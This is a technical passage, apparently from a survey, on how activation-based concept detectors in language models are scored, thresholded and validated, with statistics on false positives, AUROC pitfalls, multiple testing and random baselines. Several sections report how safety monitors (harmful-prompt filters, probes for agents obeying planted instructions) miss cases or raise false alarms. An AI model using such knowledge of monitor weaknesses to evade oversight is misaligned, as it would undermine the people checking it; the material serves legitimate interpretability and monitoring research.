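A group still needs a name, a score and a cut-off before it can detect anything. A language model usually supplies the name, as with SAE latents. Shilov and colleagues warn that their automatic labels may be wrong or too broad. It is better to test a name by collecting new text that fits it, without looking at the group's activity, and then checking whether the group responds. Shafran and colleagues ran a small version of this test with ten sentences per feature, which is too few to measure a false positive rate. A subspace for a variable needs a name for the variable and one for each value of interest.

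The obvious score for an SNMF feature is the cosine similarity or the fitted amount, and for a block it is the block's activity. The neuron communities have no obvious score, because their tests measure the effect of removing neurons, not how active the neurons are. One could add up the activities of the six "an" neurons or fit a small probe to them. However, neurons that can replace each other in producing a prediction may still respond to different text, so the results on redundancy do not show how well such a score would work. A causal test can also succeed on a concept that needs no detector. Of the 20,339 test prompts on which the full "an" community passed, 99.7 per cent ended in "an", which a text search could find.

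The cut-offs built into these methods were not designed for detection. Unsupervised chunk discovery assigns every token to its closest pattern, however poor the match. A block-sparse featurizer set to keep four blocks keeps four on every token, even if none of their concepts is present. Huang and Hahn usually treated activations as matching within a subspace if their cosine similarity was at least 0.85, which suited their search but has no link to an error rate. In the weekday example, a cut-off of 0.4 on similarity to the Monday feature would also flag Fridays, but 0.6 would not. Choosing between them requires labeled examples of both days.

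## Setting the threshold

The same score can give a useful detector or a useless one, depending on where a researcher puts the threshold. Six rules are common.

| Rule | Threshold | Labelled examples it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training deviation | Distance from the centre to the furthest example of the concept | With the concept |
| Fixed quantile | The score that a chosen share of all tokens exceed | None |
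| Mean plus standard deviations | μ + γσ, from the scores of all tokens | None |
| Maximum activation | The highest score on the training text | None |
| Best F1 | The score with the highest F1 on validation data | Both kinds |
| Fixed false positive rate | The lowest score that at most a share α of the tokens without the concept reach | Without the concept |

### Covering every known example

Population averaging uses the first rule, with the furthest of its n training occurrences setting the radius. There is a simple formula for how often this rule misses a new occurrence, provided that the researcher fixed the centre and the neurons in advance, without using these n examples. The old and new occurrences must also be exchangeable, which means that they behave like draws from one well-shuffled pile. Each of the n + 1 occurrences then has the same chance of being the furthest from the centre,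 and the detector misses the new one only if it is the furthest. Ignoring ties,

chance of a miss = 1/(n + 1)

With 19 examples the chance of a miss is 5 per cent, and with 99 it is 1 per cent. This holds for any distribution of distances and any number of neurons. These figures are averages over possible training sets, so a particular detector can do worse. With 19 examples, about one detector in seven has a true miss rate above 10 per cent.

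Wu and colleagues set the threshold with the same occurrences they use to calculate the mean and choose the neurons. This usually makes misses more common, because new occurrences tend to lie further from the mean. If the neurons are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², and the mean is calculated from n occurrences, the average squared deviation per neuron is (1 − 1/n)σ² for those occurrences and (1 + 1/n)σ² for a new one. With 19 occurrences, the average squared distance is therefore about 11 per cent larger for new ones.

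With 10 neurons, random variation mostly hides this gap, and the miss rate rises only from 5 to about 8 per cent. It rises to about 17 per cent with 100 neurons and about 70 per cent with 1,000. Distances over 1,000 neurons hardly vary, so even a small shift puts most new occurrences outside the radius. Real neurons are correlated, so 1,000 of them behave like a smaller number of independent ones. But choosing the steadiest neurons makes the problem worse, because some pass the tolerance check by luck and vary more on new text.

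Splitting the examples avoids this. A researcher can use some occurrences to fix the centre and the neurons, and the remaining m to set the radius. The formula then holds with m in place of n. The expected miss rate is high when examples are scarce. If a researcher uses 7 of 14 occurrences of "cheese" to set the radius, it is 1/8, or 12.5 per cent.

If the radius is the largest held-out distance, a single mislabelled or unusual example can make it far too large. Using the second-largest distance protects against one such example but doubles the expected miss rate to 2/(m + 1). Neither choice limits false positives, because a radius that covers every occurrence of "cheese" may also cover every occurrence of "milk". The miss-rate formula also assumes that the held-out and new occurrences are exchangeable, so it doesn't apply if the examples come from recipes and the new text is a novel.

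### Thresholds without labels

Three of the rules use only the distribution of a unit's activity. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) tried all three in a filter that blocks harmful prompts. The filter uses 134 latents from a sparse autoencoder, each with its own threshold.

A threshold set at a fixed quantile flags a fixed share of the training tokens, however common the concept is. At the 99th percentile, that share is 1 per cent. If the concept occurs on 0.1 per cent of tokens, at least nine flags in ten are wrong. If it occurs on 5 per cent, the detector misses at least four cases in five. For sparse latents, different quantiles can also give the same threshold. A latent that is active on only 0.5 per cent of tokens has a 95th and a 99th percentile of zero, so both thresholds flag every token on which it is active.

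Setting the threshold at the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation makes sense for normally distributed scores, where a multiple of 3 leaves 0.13 per cent of tokens above it. Latent activity is far from normally distributed, so the same multiple can flag every active token or none. Suppose a latent has an activity of 10 on 1 per cent of tokens and zero on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1, so the threshold is about 3.1 and the detector flags every active token. If the latent is instead active on 20 per cent of tokens, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 4 and the threshold is 14, so the detector flags nothing.

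The maximum score depends on a single token and can only rise as the training text grows. If the scores are exchangeable, a new token exceeds the highest of N training scores with probability 1/(N + 1), by the same argument as for the largest deviation. A detector that used the maximum from a million training tokens as its threshold would therefore almost never fire on similar text.

The threshold depends as much on the choice of text as on the formula. Aswal and Hudelot trained their autoencoder on 1,500 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and calculated the thresholds on the same data. A level of activity that is unusually high for harmful prompts may not be unusual for harmless ones.

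### Thresholds from labelled validation data

With labels for both classes, a researcher can try every threshold and keep the one with the highest F1, which accounts for both false positives and missed cases. The threshold this selects depends on how common the concept is in the validation data. Suppose a low threshold catches 90 per cent of cases with a 10 per cent false positive rate, and a high one catches 60 per cent with a 1 per cent false positive rate. The low threshold has the higher F1 if half the examples contain the concept, but the high one does if only 1 per cent contain it.

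| Share of examples with the concept | F1, low threshold | F1, high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.46 |

On balanced data the rule selects the low threshold, which is wrong for text where the concept is rare. If a score is useless, the rule may even select a threshold that flags everything, since that gives an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data.

Researchers can set the threshold by fixing the false positive rate, which doesn't depend on how common the concept is. They collect text without the concept, decide what share α of it the detector may flag, and use the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. This method doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch a given share of real cases. It also needs a lot of text, and its reliability depends on how well they choose that text.

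Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how much is needed. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent examples without the concept. If more than 5 per cent of all such examples really score above it, then every one of the m examples must have come from the other 95 per cent. The chance of this is below 0.95^m, which first drops under 5 per cent at m = 59. In general, to be 95 per cent sure that the true rate is at most α,

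m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

| False positive limit | Independent examples without the concept |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With these minimum numbers, the threshold must be high enough that no example exceeds it. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. With 372 examples and a 5 per cent limit, Gao could set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score, which left 11 examples above it. A threshold that left 5 per cent of the sample above it would have allowed 18, but given less confidence.

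The examples also have to be independent. A thousand tokens from one document share a topic and a style, so they count for much less than a thousand tokens from different documents. In one of Gao's tests, on an agent that used a web browser, the recordings without the target behaviour came from only 23 task templates. This was too few even for a 10 per cent limit, so Gao set no threshold.

### From tokens to passages

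Many applications need one decision about a whole passage, and the obvious rule is to flag a passage if any of its tokens passes the threshold. Every token is then another chance for a false alarm. If each of n tokens has a false positive rate of p and the errors are independent, the rate for the passage is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A rate of 1 per cent per token becomes 63 per cent for a 100-token passage. Keeping the passage rate at 5 per cent would require a token rate of about 0.05 per cent.

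Errors in real text tend to cluster, which lowers the passage rate. Gao notes that without independence, the rate can be anywhere from p to np, capped at 100 per cent. With 20 tokens and a 1 per cent rate per token, the passage rate could be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent. A researcher therefore can't work out from the token rate alone how often the detector will flag a harmless passage.

It is better to set the threshold on whole passages from the start. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, do this for detectors of repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same text until it runs out of space. They take the highest token score in each healthy response and choose the lowest threshold at which no more than a set share of those responses raises an alarm. This accounts for any correlation between tokens, but the false-alarm rate holds only for responses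 of similar length. If a threshold gives 5 per cent false alarms on passages of 100 tokens, it could give about 40 per cent on passages of 1,000, which contain ten times as many chances for a false alarm.

Requiring several flags is another way to reduce false alarms. Aswal and Hudelot compared several such rules on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

| Rule for blocking a prompt | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
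|---|---|---|
| Any latent fires on any token | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 different latents fire somewhere in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 10 firings in total | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| At least 8 latents fire on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| All 134 latents fire somewhere in the prompt | 0% | 0% |

The first rule blocks almost everything, even though each latent's threshold is 3.5 standard deviations above its mean. Requiring eight latents to exceed their thresholds on the same token removes most of the false alarms and lowers detection by only 14 percentage points. This stricter rule still blocks more than one in five harmless prompts, which is too many for an ordinary chatbot. The rates may also be too favourable, because the researchers searched for the best settings and don't describe a separate validation set for that search.

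### Rare concepts

A detector with a low false positive rate can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a concept occurs on 0.1 per cent of tokens, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Among 100,000 tokens, 100 have the concept and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, a precision of 8 per cent. On a balanced test set, the same detector would have a precision of 99 per cent. The general formula, with π for the share of tokens that have the concept, is

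precision = (π × true positive rate) / (π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

This detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.01 per cent to reach 90 per cent precision without losing any detections. Confirming that rate takes about 30,000 independent examples without the concept, according to Gao's formula, and few studies of concept detection use close to that many. It takes less work to treat the flagged tokens as a shortlist and check them with a slower, more accurate method. That means checking 1,089 tokens instead of 100,000, and the shortlist contains nine of every ten real cases.

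### A few strong tokens

A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms will miss many tokens that have the concept. This may not matter for a decision about a whole passage, as long as one token scores above the threshold. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that the clearest evidence for a concept tends to be concentrated in a few tokens with very high scores. They call these tokens SuperActivators.

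The researchers studied images as well as text. When a transformer processes an image, each token represents a small patch. For each concept, they calculated a direction and used it to score each token by a weighted sum of its activations. They then compared the scores of tokens labelled with the concept to those of tokens from samples without it. In OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs with labelled surfaces, the two sets of scores overlapped heavily in early layers and less in deeper ones. At the best layer, only about 40 per cent of tokens with the concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from photographs without it, but most photographs with the concept contained at least one token that did.

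That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because a photograph with several patches containing the concept has several chances to pass. If it has five such patches, and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of passing, at least one will pass in 92 per cent of cases. But a threshold at the 98th percentile also lets through 2 per cent of patches without the concept. By the same calculation, a photograph of 100 such patches would have an 87 per cent chance of a false alarm, so a working threshold has to be higher. The separation was also generally weaker in text than in images.

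Goldberg and colleagues trace the high scores to attention. Their explanation concerns attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens, and in particular heads that both read and write along the concept's direction. If token i has score sᵢ, such a head gives token j an attention weight proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ), where γ is the strength of the reading. The new score is

new sᵢ = sᵢ + λ × (average of all the scores, using token i's attention weights)

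where λ is the strength of the writing. A token with a high score pays most attention to other tokens with high scores, and itself, so it receives a large increase. A token with a score near zero spreads its attention evenly and receives little.

Suppose one token scores 2, another scores 1 and 98 score 0, with γ and λ both equal to 1. After one step the scores are about 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two tokens has grown from 1 to 1.57, while the gap between the second token and the rest has grown only to 1.13. After another step the scores are about 5.3, 1.7 and 0.1, so the top token now scores far above the others. The researchers prove that gaps at the top grow faster when the attention-weighted scores are skewed, with a few high values and many low ones.

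Eventually, once several tokens have high scores, they all attend almost entirely to the highest-scoring one and receive nearly the same increase, so the relative differences between their scores shrink. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers for this effect to dominate. They found heads of the right type for every concept in every model they studied, and removing these heads narrowed the gaps more than removing random heads did. The theory does not explain where the initial differences come from. It also assumes that every token can attend to every other, but in most language models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

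The resulting detector scores each sample by its highest token score and uses the threshold that gives the best F1 on validation data. The table compares it with other ways of reaching one decision per sample in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which reads both images and text. The "summary token" is a token whose vector represents the whole sample, and "prompting" means asking the model directly whether the concept is present.

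| Dataset | Last token | Average over tokens | Summary token | Prompting | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (software reviews) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
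| GoEmotions (emotions in text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Using the highest token score works best in all six cases, by 6 to 14 points over the next best method. Averaging dilutes a concept that appears in only a small part of a sample. If 5 tokens in 100 have it, the average score rises by only a twentieth of the increase in those tokens. The last token often isn't about the concept. The F1 on emotions is still only 0.45, so the method improves detection without making it reliable.

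The researchers then varied the share of tokens with the concept that could pass the threshold. For most concepts, F1 peaked when only the top 5 to 10 per cent passed. Lowering the threshold further reduced F1 because it added too many false detections along with the true ones. A fixed setting of 10 per cent, with no tuning for each concept, beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets. Sparse autoencoder latents gave similar results at every setting, probably because their training already removes most weak activity.

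This is almost the opposite of the largest-deviation rule. The right approach depends on the task. A detector that misses 90 per cent of the tokens with a concept may work well for deciding whether an essay contains a counterclaim, but it would work poorly for marking where the counterclaim begins and ends.

### What a good AUROC can hide

Many studies report only the AUROC, which can hide how a detector performs at the threshold someone will use. For example, two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.9 but perform very differently at the same false positive rate. The first scores 90 per cent of the real cases above all other text and the remaining 10 per cent below it. The second scores every real case above 90 per cent of the other text but below the remaining 10 per cent. If at most 5 per cent of the other text can be flagged, the first detector catches 90 per cent of the real cases and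 the second catches none.

Gao found examples nearly as extreme in detectors for AI agents and other language models. The thresholds in the table were set on separate data, with false positives limited to 5 or 10 per cent.

| What the detector looks for | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit | Actual false positives, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
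| Upcoming refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Agent obeys a planted instruction (average activation) | 0.922 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Agent obeys a planted instruction (last token) | 0.803 | 5% | 53% | 18.7% |

The third detector caught none of 38 cases at the stricter limit. Part of the explanation is that its AUROC compares single attempts at a task, while the limit applies to groups of ten attempts, any of which can set off a false alarm. The threshold in the last row was set on 100 safe cases and should have kept false positives under 10 per cent, but 14 of 75 safe test cases raised an alarm. If the two sets had come from the same source, there would have been about a 0.2 per cent chance of a result that bad, so the test cases must have differed from those used to set the threshold.

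Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate is fairer. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) did this for detectors of harmful requests in 15 models, using each model's own refusals as the standard. If a model refused 24 harmless prompts, they set each detector's threshold so that it also flagged 24 harmless prompts. They then counted how many harmful prompts each detector caught.

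On held-out prompts similar to the training data, the activation detectors all had an AUROC of at least 0.998. The researchers then tested rewritten prompts, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones with violent-sounding words. The typical model refused 32 per cent of the harmful prompts and 4.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Latent Guard is a published detector that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. At the same false positive rate of 4.5 per cent, it caught only 23 per cent of the harmful prompts when it read the last token of the user's request, but 44 per cent when it read the last token before the model's reply. The signal at that later token largely follows the model's decision to refuse, so it is a weak independent check on that decision.

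Detectors with nearly identical AUROCs also caught different numbers of harmful prompts. The figures are medians over the 15 models, and the first three detectors had 2,000 training examples per class.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 0.811 | 34.9% |
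| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 0.811 | 39.5% |

Even at a matched false positive rate, a comparison between two detectors depends on which harmless text is used to set the threshold. When Mishra and colleagues used only the harmless prompts with violent-sounding words, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did. When they used only harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), it caught 8 points fewer. At the threshold set with the violent-sounding prompts, the probe also flagged 59 per cent of the jailbreak-style harmless prompts, compared with 4 per cent for refusal.

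*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) shows the ranking of two detectors reversing at a fixed threshold. The researchers wrote groups of physics problems in which only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They called a group sensitive if changing the detail lowered a model's probability for the correct answer by a factor of at least about 1.65. They then tried to predict which groups were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

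| Predictor | AUROC | Sensitive groups missed at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Nine features of the prompt and output | 0.705 | 85.7% |
| Uncertainty of the next-token prediction | 0.727 | 64.3% |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.760 | 71.4% |
| Probe and the nine features together | 0.772 | 71.4% |

The probe has a higher AUROC than the simple measure of uncertainty, but it misses more of the sensitive groups (71.4 per cent against 64.3). Neither difference is firmly established. The test had only 70 sensitive groups and 65 stable ones, so the threshold depends on six or seven stable groups, and the difference in misses is five groups. The table does show that all four predictors miss most of the sensitive groups at this threshold, which an AUROC above 0.7 does not reveal.

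AUROC can also fail to reflect when a detector fires. De Negri and colleagues scored each response by its highest-scoring token and found that detectors at every layer of one model separated looping from healthy responses with an AUROC above 0.96. But the detector at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before a loop as the detector at the worst layer. The highest-scoring token was usually deep inside the loop, too late to prevent it. Among 27 probes, ranking by AUROC agreed only weakly with ranking by early warning (a rank correlation of 0.33). Measuring early warning on validation data predicted the test ranking far better (0.94).

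Researchers can also train a detector for the range of false positive rates they intend to use. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a detector of upcoming refusals to rank examples well only at false positive rates below 10 per cent. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 per cent limit it caught 81 per cent of refusals instead of 78, with fewer false positives. A version trained for the 5 per cent limit did worse than the original, catching 57 per cent instead of 72. At such low rates only a handful of high-scoring examples determine the result, so training is as unreliable as setting the threshold.

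## False positives created by the search, and the controls that expose them

A search through thousands of candidates can turn up a "cheese neuron" that has nothing to do with cheese, because a few candidates will separate the labelled examples by luck. If a researcher reports only those, the resulting detector will fail on new text at any threshold. This differs from the error of a cheese detector that flags "milk", which a stricter threshold or more neurons may fix.

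### How luck produces a perfect neuron

Suppose a researcher has 10 tokens with a concept and 10 without it, and looks for a single coordinate that separates them. If a coordinate is unrelated to the concept, every ordering of its 20 readings is equally likely. The 10 tokens with the concept can occupy 184,756 different sets of ranks. In two of these they take all the highest or all the lowest places, so the coordinate separates the groups perfectly with probability 2/184,756, or about 1 in 92,000. LLaMA-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates in each of 32 layers, or 131,072 in total, so the expected number of perfect separators is

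131,072 × 2/184,756 ≈ 1.4

Near-perfect separation by chance is far more common than perfect separation. By the same calculation, about 197 coordinates unrelated to the concept would have an AUROC of at least 0.9 in one direction or the other.

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a coordinate that separates the examples by chance in layer 12 will often do so in layers 11 and 13 too. A researcher could easily mistake these repeated results for independent confirmation.

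Increasing the sample to 20 tokens of each kind reduces the expected number of perfect separators arising by chance to about 0.000002. This assumes the examples are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can still split 40 examples in almost any way, so its training accuracy is no evidence that it has detected the concept.

Every setting a researcher tries adds candidates. Population averaging, with 40 tolerances and 32 layers, gives 1,280 versions of each chunk. Choosing the best one on the test set inflates its measured accuracy. On 15 examples with a concept and 15 without, a useless detector is right 50 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The best of 32 independent useless detectors would be right about 69 per cent of the time on average.

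### Held-out data, shuffled labels and corrections

Testing the chosen neuron on new examples rules out most false positives. An unrelated neuron that separated the original 20 tokens has only a 1 in 184,756 chance of separating another 20 in the same direction. But this test works only if the new examples play no part in choosing the neuron. A researcher who tries 200 neurons on them and reports the best is searching again, so the result may be due to chance.

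When there are too few examples to set some aside, the researcher can shuffle the labels. This means assigning the labels to the examples at random, repeating the entire search, including the choice of layer and settings, and recording the best score. After B shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffled searches that scored at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 99 shuffled searches match the real one, p is 0.04. In the search with 10 tokens of each kind, up to three quarters of the shuffles would also produce a perfect neuron, so finding one with the real labels would be unremarkable. *ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for finding concept neurons, applies each shuffle to the labels of all concepts at once, which preserves relations between them, such as every poodle being a dog. If several tokens come from each document, shuffling whole documents is safer.

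Another approach is to require stronger evidence as the number of candidates grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual p-value limit of 0.05 by the number of tests. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses it in a search for concept neurons in models of tabular data. For 131,072 coordinates, the limit becomes about 0.0000004. A coordinate that perfectly separates 10 tokens of one kind from 10 of another has a p-value of about 0.00001, so no coordinate could pass with so few examples. The researcher would need at least 13 tokens of each kind.

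The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which is stricter than necessary when many neurons respond to a concept. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected neurons that are false positives. If 15 coordinates separate the 20 tokens perfectly and about 1.4 would be expected to do so by chance, the estimated share of false positives is roughly 9 per cent, so the method would accept all 15 at a limit of 10 per cent.

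Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate in a search of the 512 most active SAE latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film reviews labelled positive or negative. Each latent got a "knockoff", a synthetic variable with the same correlations to the other latents but no information of its own about the label. Enkhbayar then trained an L1 probe on all 1,024 variables. A useless latent is equally likely to get a larger or a smaller weight than its knockoff, so the number of knockoffs that outweigh their latents by a given margin estimates the number of useless latents that outweigh their knockoffs by that margin. With the false discovery rate limited to 10 per cent, Enkhbayar selected 129 latents, which means at most 11 knockoffs outweighed their latents by the margin used for selection.

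The guarantee depends on knockoffs that closely resemble the real latents. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which poorly fits latents that are exactly zero on much of the text. Enkhbayar also treats the 383 unselected latents as noise, but an L1 probe can leave out a useful latent because that latent duplicates one already chosen.

### Confounds and the choice of negatives

None of these methods protects against a confound, a property that accompanies the concept in both the original examples and the new ones. If a researcher wants to detect passages that mention cheesecake, the confounds a detector can use as shortcuts depend on the negatives, the passages that don't mention it.

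| Passages without "cheesecake" | What a detector could respond to instead |
|---|---|
| Legal contracts | Food |
| Soup recipes | Desserts, or the token "cheese" |
| Articles about cheese | Desserts, or the token "cake" |
| Menus that list cheese and cake separately | The two tokens appearing side by side |

A detector of the token "cheese" would do very well at separating cheesecake text from soup recipes without cheese, both in training and on held-out data, and would beat every shuffled search. It would fail against the articles about cheese and the menus because they also contain the token. Position can be a shortcut too. If "cheesecake" always ends its sentence and the negatives come from the middle of sentences, a detector of sentence endings would look perfect.

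The choice of negatives also affects how specialised a neuron seems. *ConceptTracer* notes that its measure of selectivity, which compares a neuron's response to one concept with its responses to the others, tends to be higher when the list of concepts is shorter. For example, a neuron that responds to both cheese and milk may seem specific to cheese if the list contains only cheese, contracts and thunder.

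Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, describe a method called delineation for building better negative examples. They used 30,000 short extracts from old books as templates. For each template, a language model wrote one example with the concept and one without it, both copying the template's sentence structure. In one pair for ambition, one speaker announces a plan to reach a million followers and the other wants followers to see a post. The researchers refined a separate prompt until it agreed with at least 90 per cent of their own labels, then used it to relabel every example. They kept only the pairs whose two examples received opposite labels. This produced between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each of four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

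Both halves of each pair share the same sentence structure, so a probe cannot use structure as a shortcut, but it can still use vocabulary. In Llama-3-8B, a linear probe for ambition reached about 91 per cent accuracy when applied to the last token in the middle layers. A probe given only the average of the token embeddings, before the model had done any processing, reached 87 per cent. Word choice alone therefore predicts most of the labels, even in carefully matched pairs.

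Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that detecting concepts in longer texts does require the model's computation. They wrote stories of 32 sentences in which the concept appears in only two. The last-token probe's output rose and fell with the concept, but the output of a probe on the average of all tokens so far did not. But an average over a whole story would hide any brief change, including a change in vocabulary. Averaging the embeddings of only the current sentence would be a fairer comparison.

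They also trained probes on shuffled labels, and accuracy on the real test labels fell to about 50 per cent. They take this as evidence that the probes do not learn the concepts by themselves, but the result was inevitable because shuffled labels contain no information about the real ones. Measuring how much a probe can learn by itself requires testing it on the same arbitrary rule it was trained on.

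### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced such a test. Their main example was detecting parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. "Cheese" might always have tag 7 and "cake" tag 31. There is no grammar to find, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

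selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network is no better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which would help a probe with both the real task and the control task.

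Later work criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the task always gives a word the same tag, although a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. This makes the best possible solution a look-up table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words, which is unlike any natural language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easy it is to recognise words in the model's activity, as well as on the probe's capacity.

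The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends the method and says high selectivity shows that the model genuinely encodes the property. This claim is too strong, because the property could already be easy to read from the token embeddings. Checking for this requires changing the model rather than the labels.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. In its simplest demonstration, an uncorrected search found components of a completely random BERT model that correlated with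 the sentiment of film reviews. A correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations. The paper argues that interpretability also has a worse problem, which the correction would not fix: some effects are well above chance but no larger in a trained network than in a random one.

The paper proposes to run the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the model and calculate p as for shuffled labels. With 100 random copies of BERT, it found the following:

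- **Sentiment of film reviews:** Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.
- **Parts of speech:** Only the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random copies.

A random network can do this well because it still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn whether "dreadful" or "delightful" goes with bad reviews. The paper adds that the trained model does have the information. The comparison measures how much training has added to what was already in the text.

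Which parts to randomise depends on the question. In a test on place locations, the researchers kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers above them. A probe could predict about 45 per cent of the variance in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone. With random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent by the end of the model. With the trained layers it stayed slightly higher, and the difference was significant in the last few layers. The model therefore does process location, but most of the information the probe uses was already in the embeddings.

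SAEs have done badly in similar comparisons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs to trained and randomised Pythia models. They had a language model describe each latent, then scored the description by how well it could be used to predict where the latent was active. In the larger models, trained and randomised networks had similar scores, but their latents differed. Most latents in randomised models responded to only one or a few tokens, whatever the layer, while those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A description such as "active on the word *cheese*" can be accurate for either kind of model, so a high score does not mean that the latent reflects anything the model has learned.

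Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed either the latents' directions or their patterns of activity at random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs; 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few latents; and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. If partly random SAEs do about as well, these scores cannot show that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

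### Would a second search find the same neurons?

A group of neurons can pass all these tests and still be an arbitrary choice among many equally good groups. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined a claim in *H-Neurons* (2025) that a tiny set of MLP neurons detects and controls hallucination, the production of false answers. They asked Gemma 3 4B questions from three collections, ten times each, and kept only those it always or never answered correctly. They then used an L1 probe to search the activity of all 348,160 MLP neurons during the answers.

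The probe used only nine neurons for general trivia (AUROC 0.81), eight for biomedical questions (0.97) and four for web searches (0.63). Cavus and colleagues then applied five checks. The table gives three of them, with a repeat of the trivia search that selected ten neurons.

| Check | Warning sign | Trivia | Biomedical | Web searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 (positive or negative) with an unselected one | Above 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
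| Overlap between searches on resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top of an L2 probe | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a similar neuron outside the selected set. An L1 penalty tends to keep one of two similar neurons and drop the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. An L2 penalty spreads the weight between them, so a large disagreement between the L1 and L2 probes is another sign of interchangeable neurons. Overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. An overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten neurons share only six or seven.

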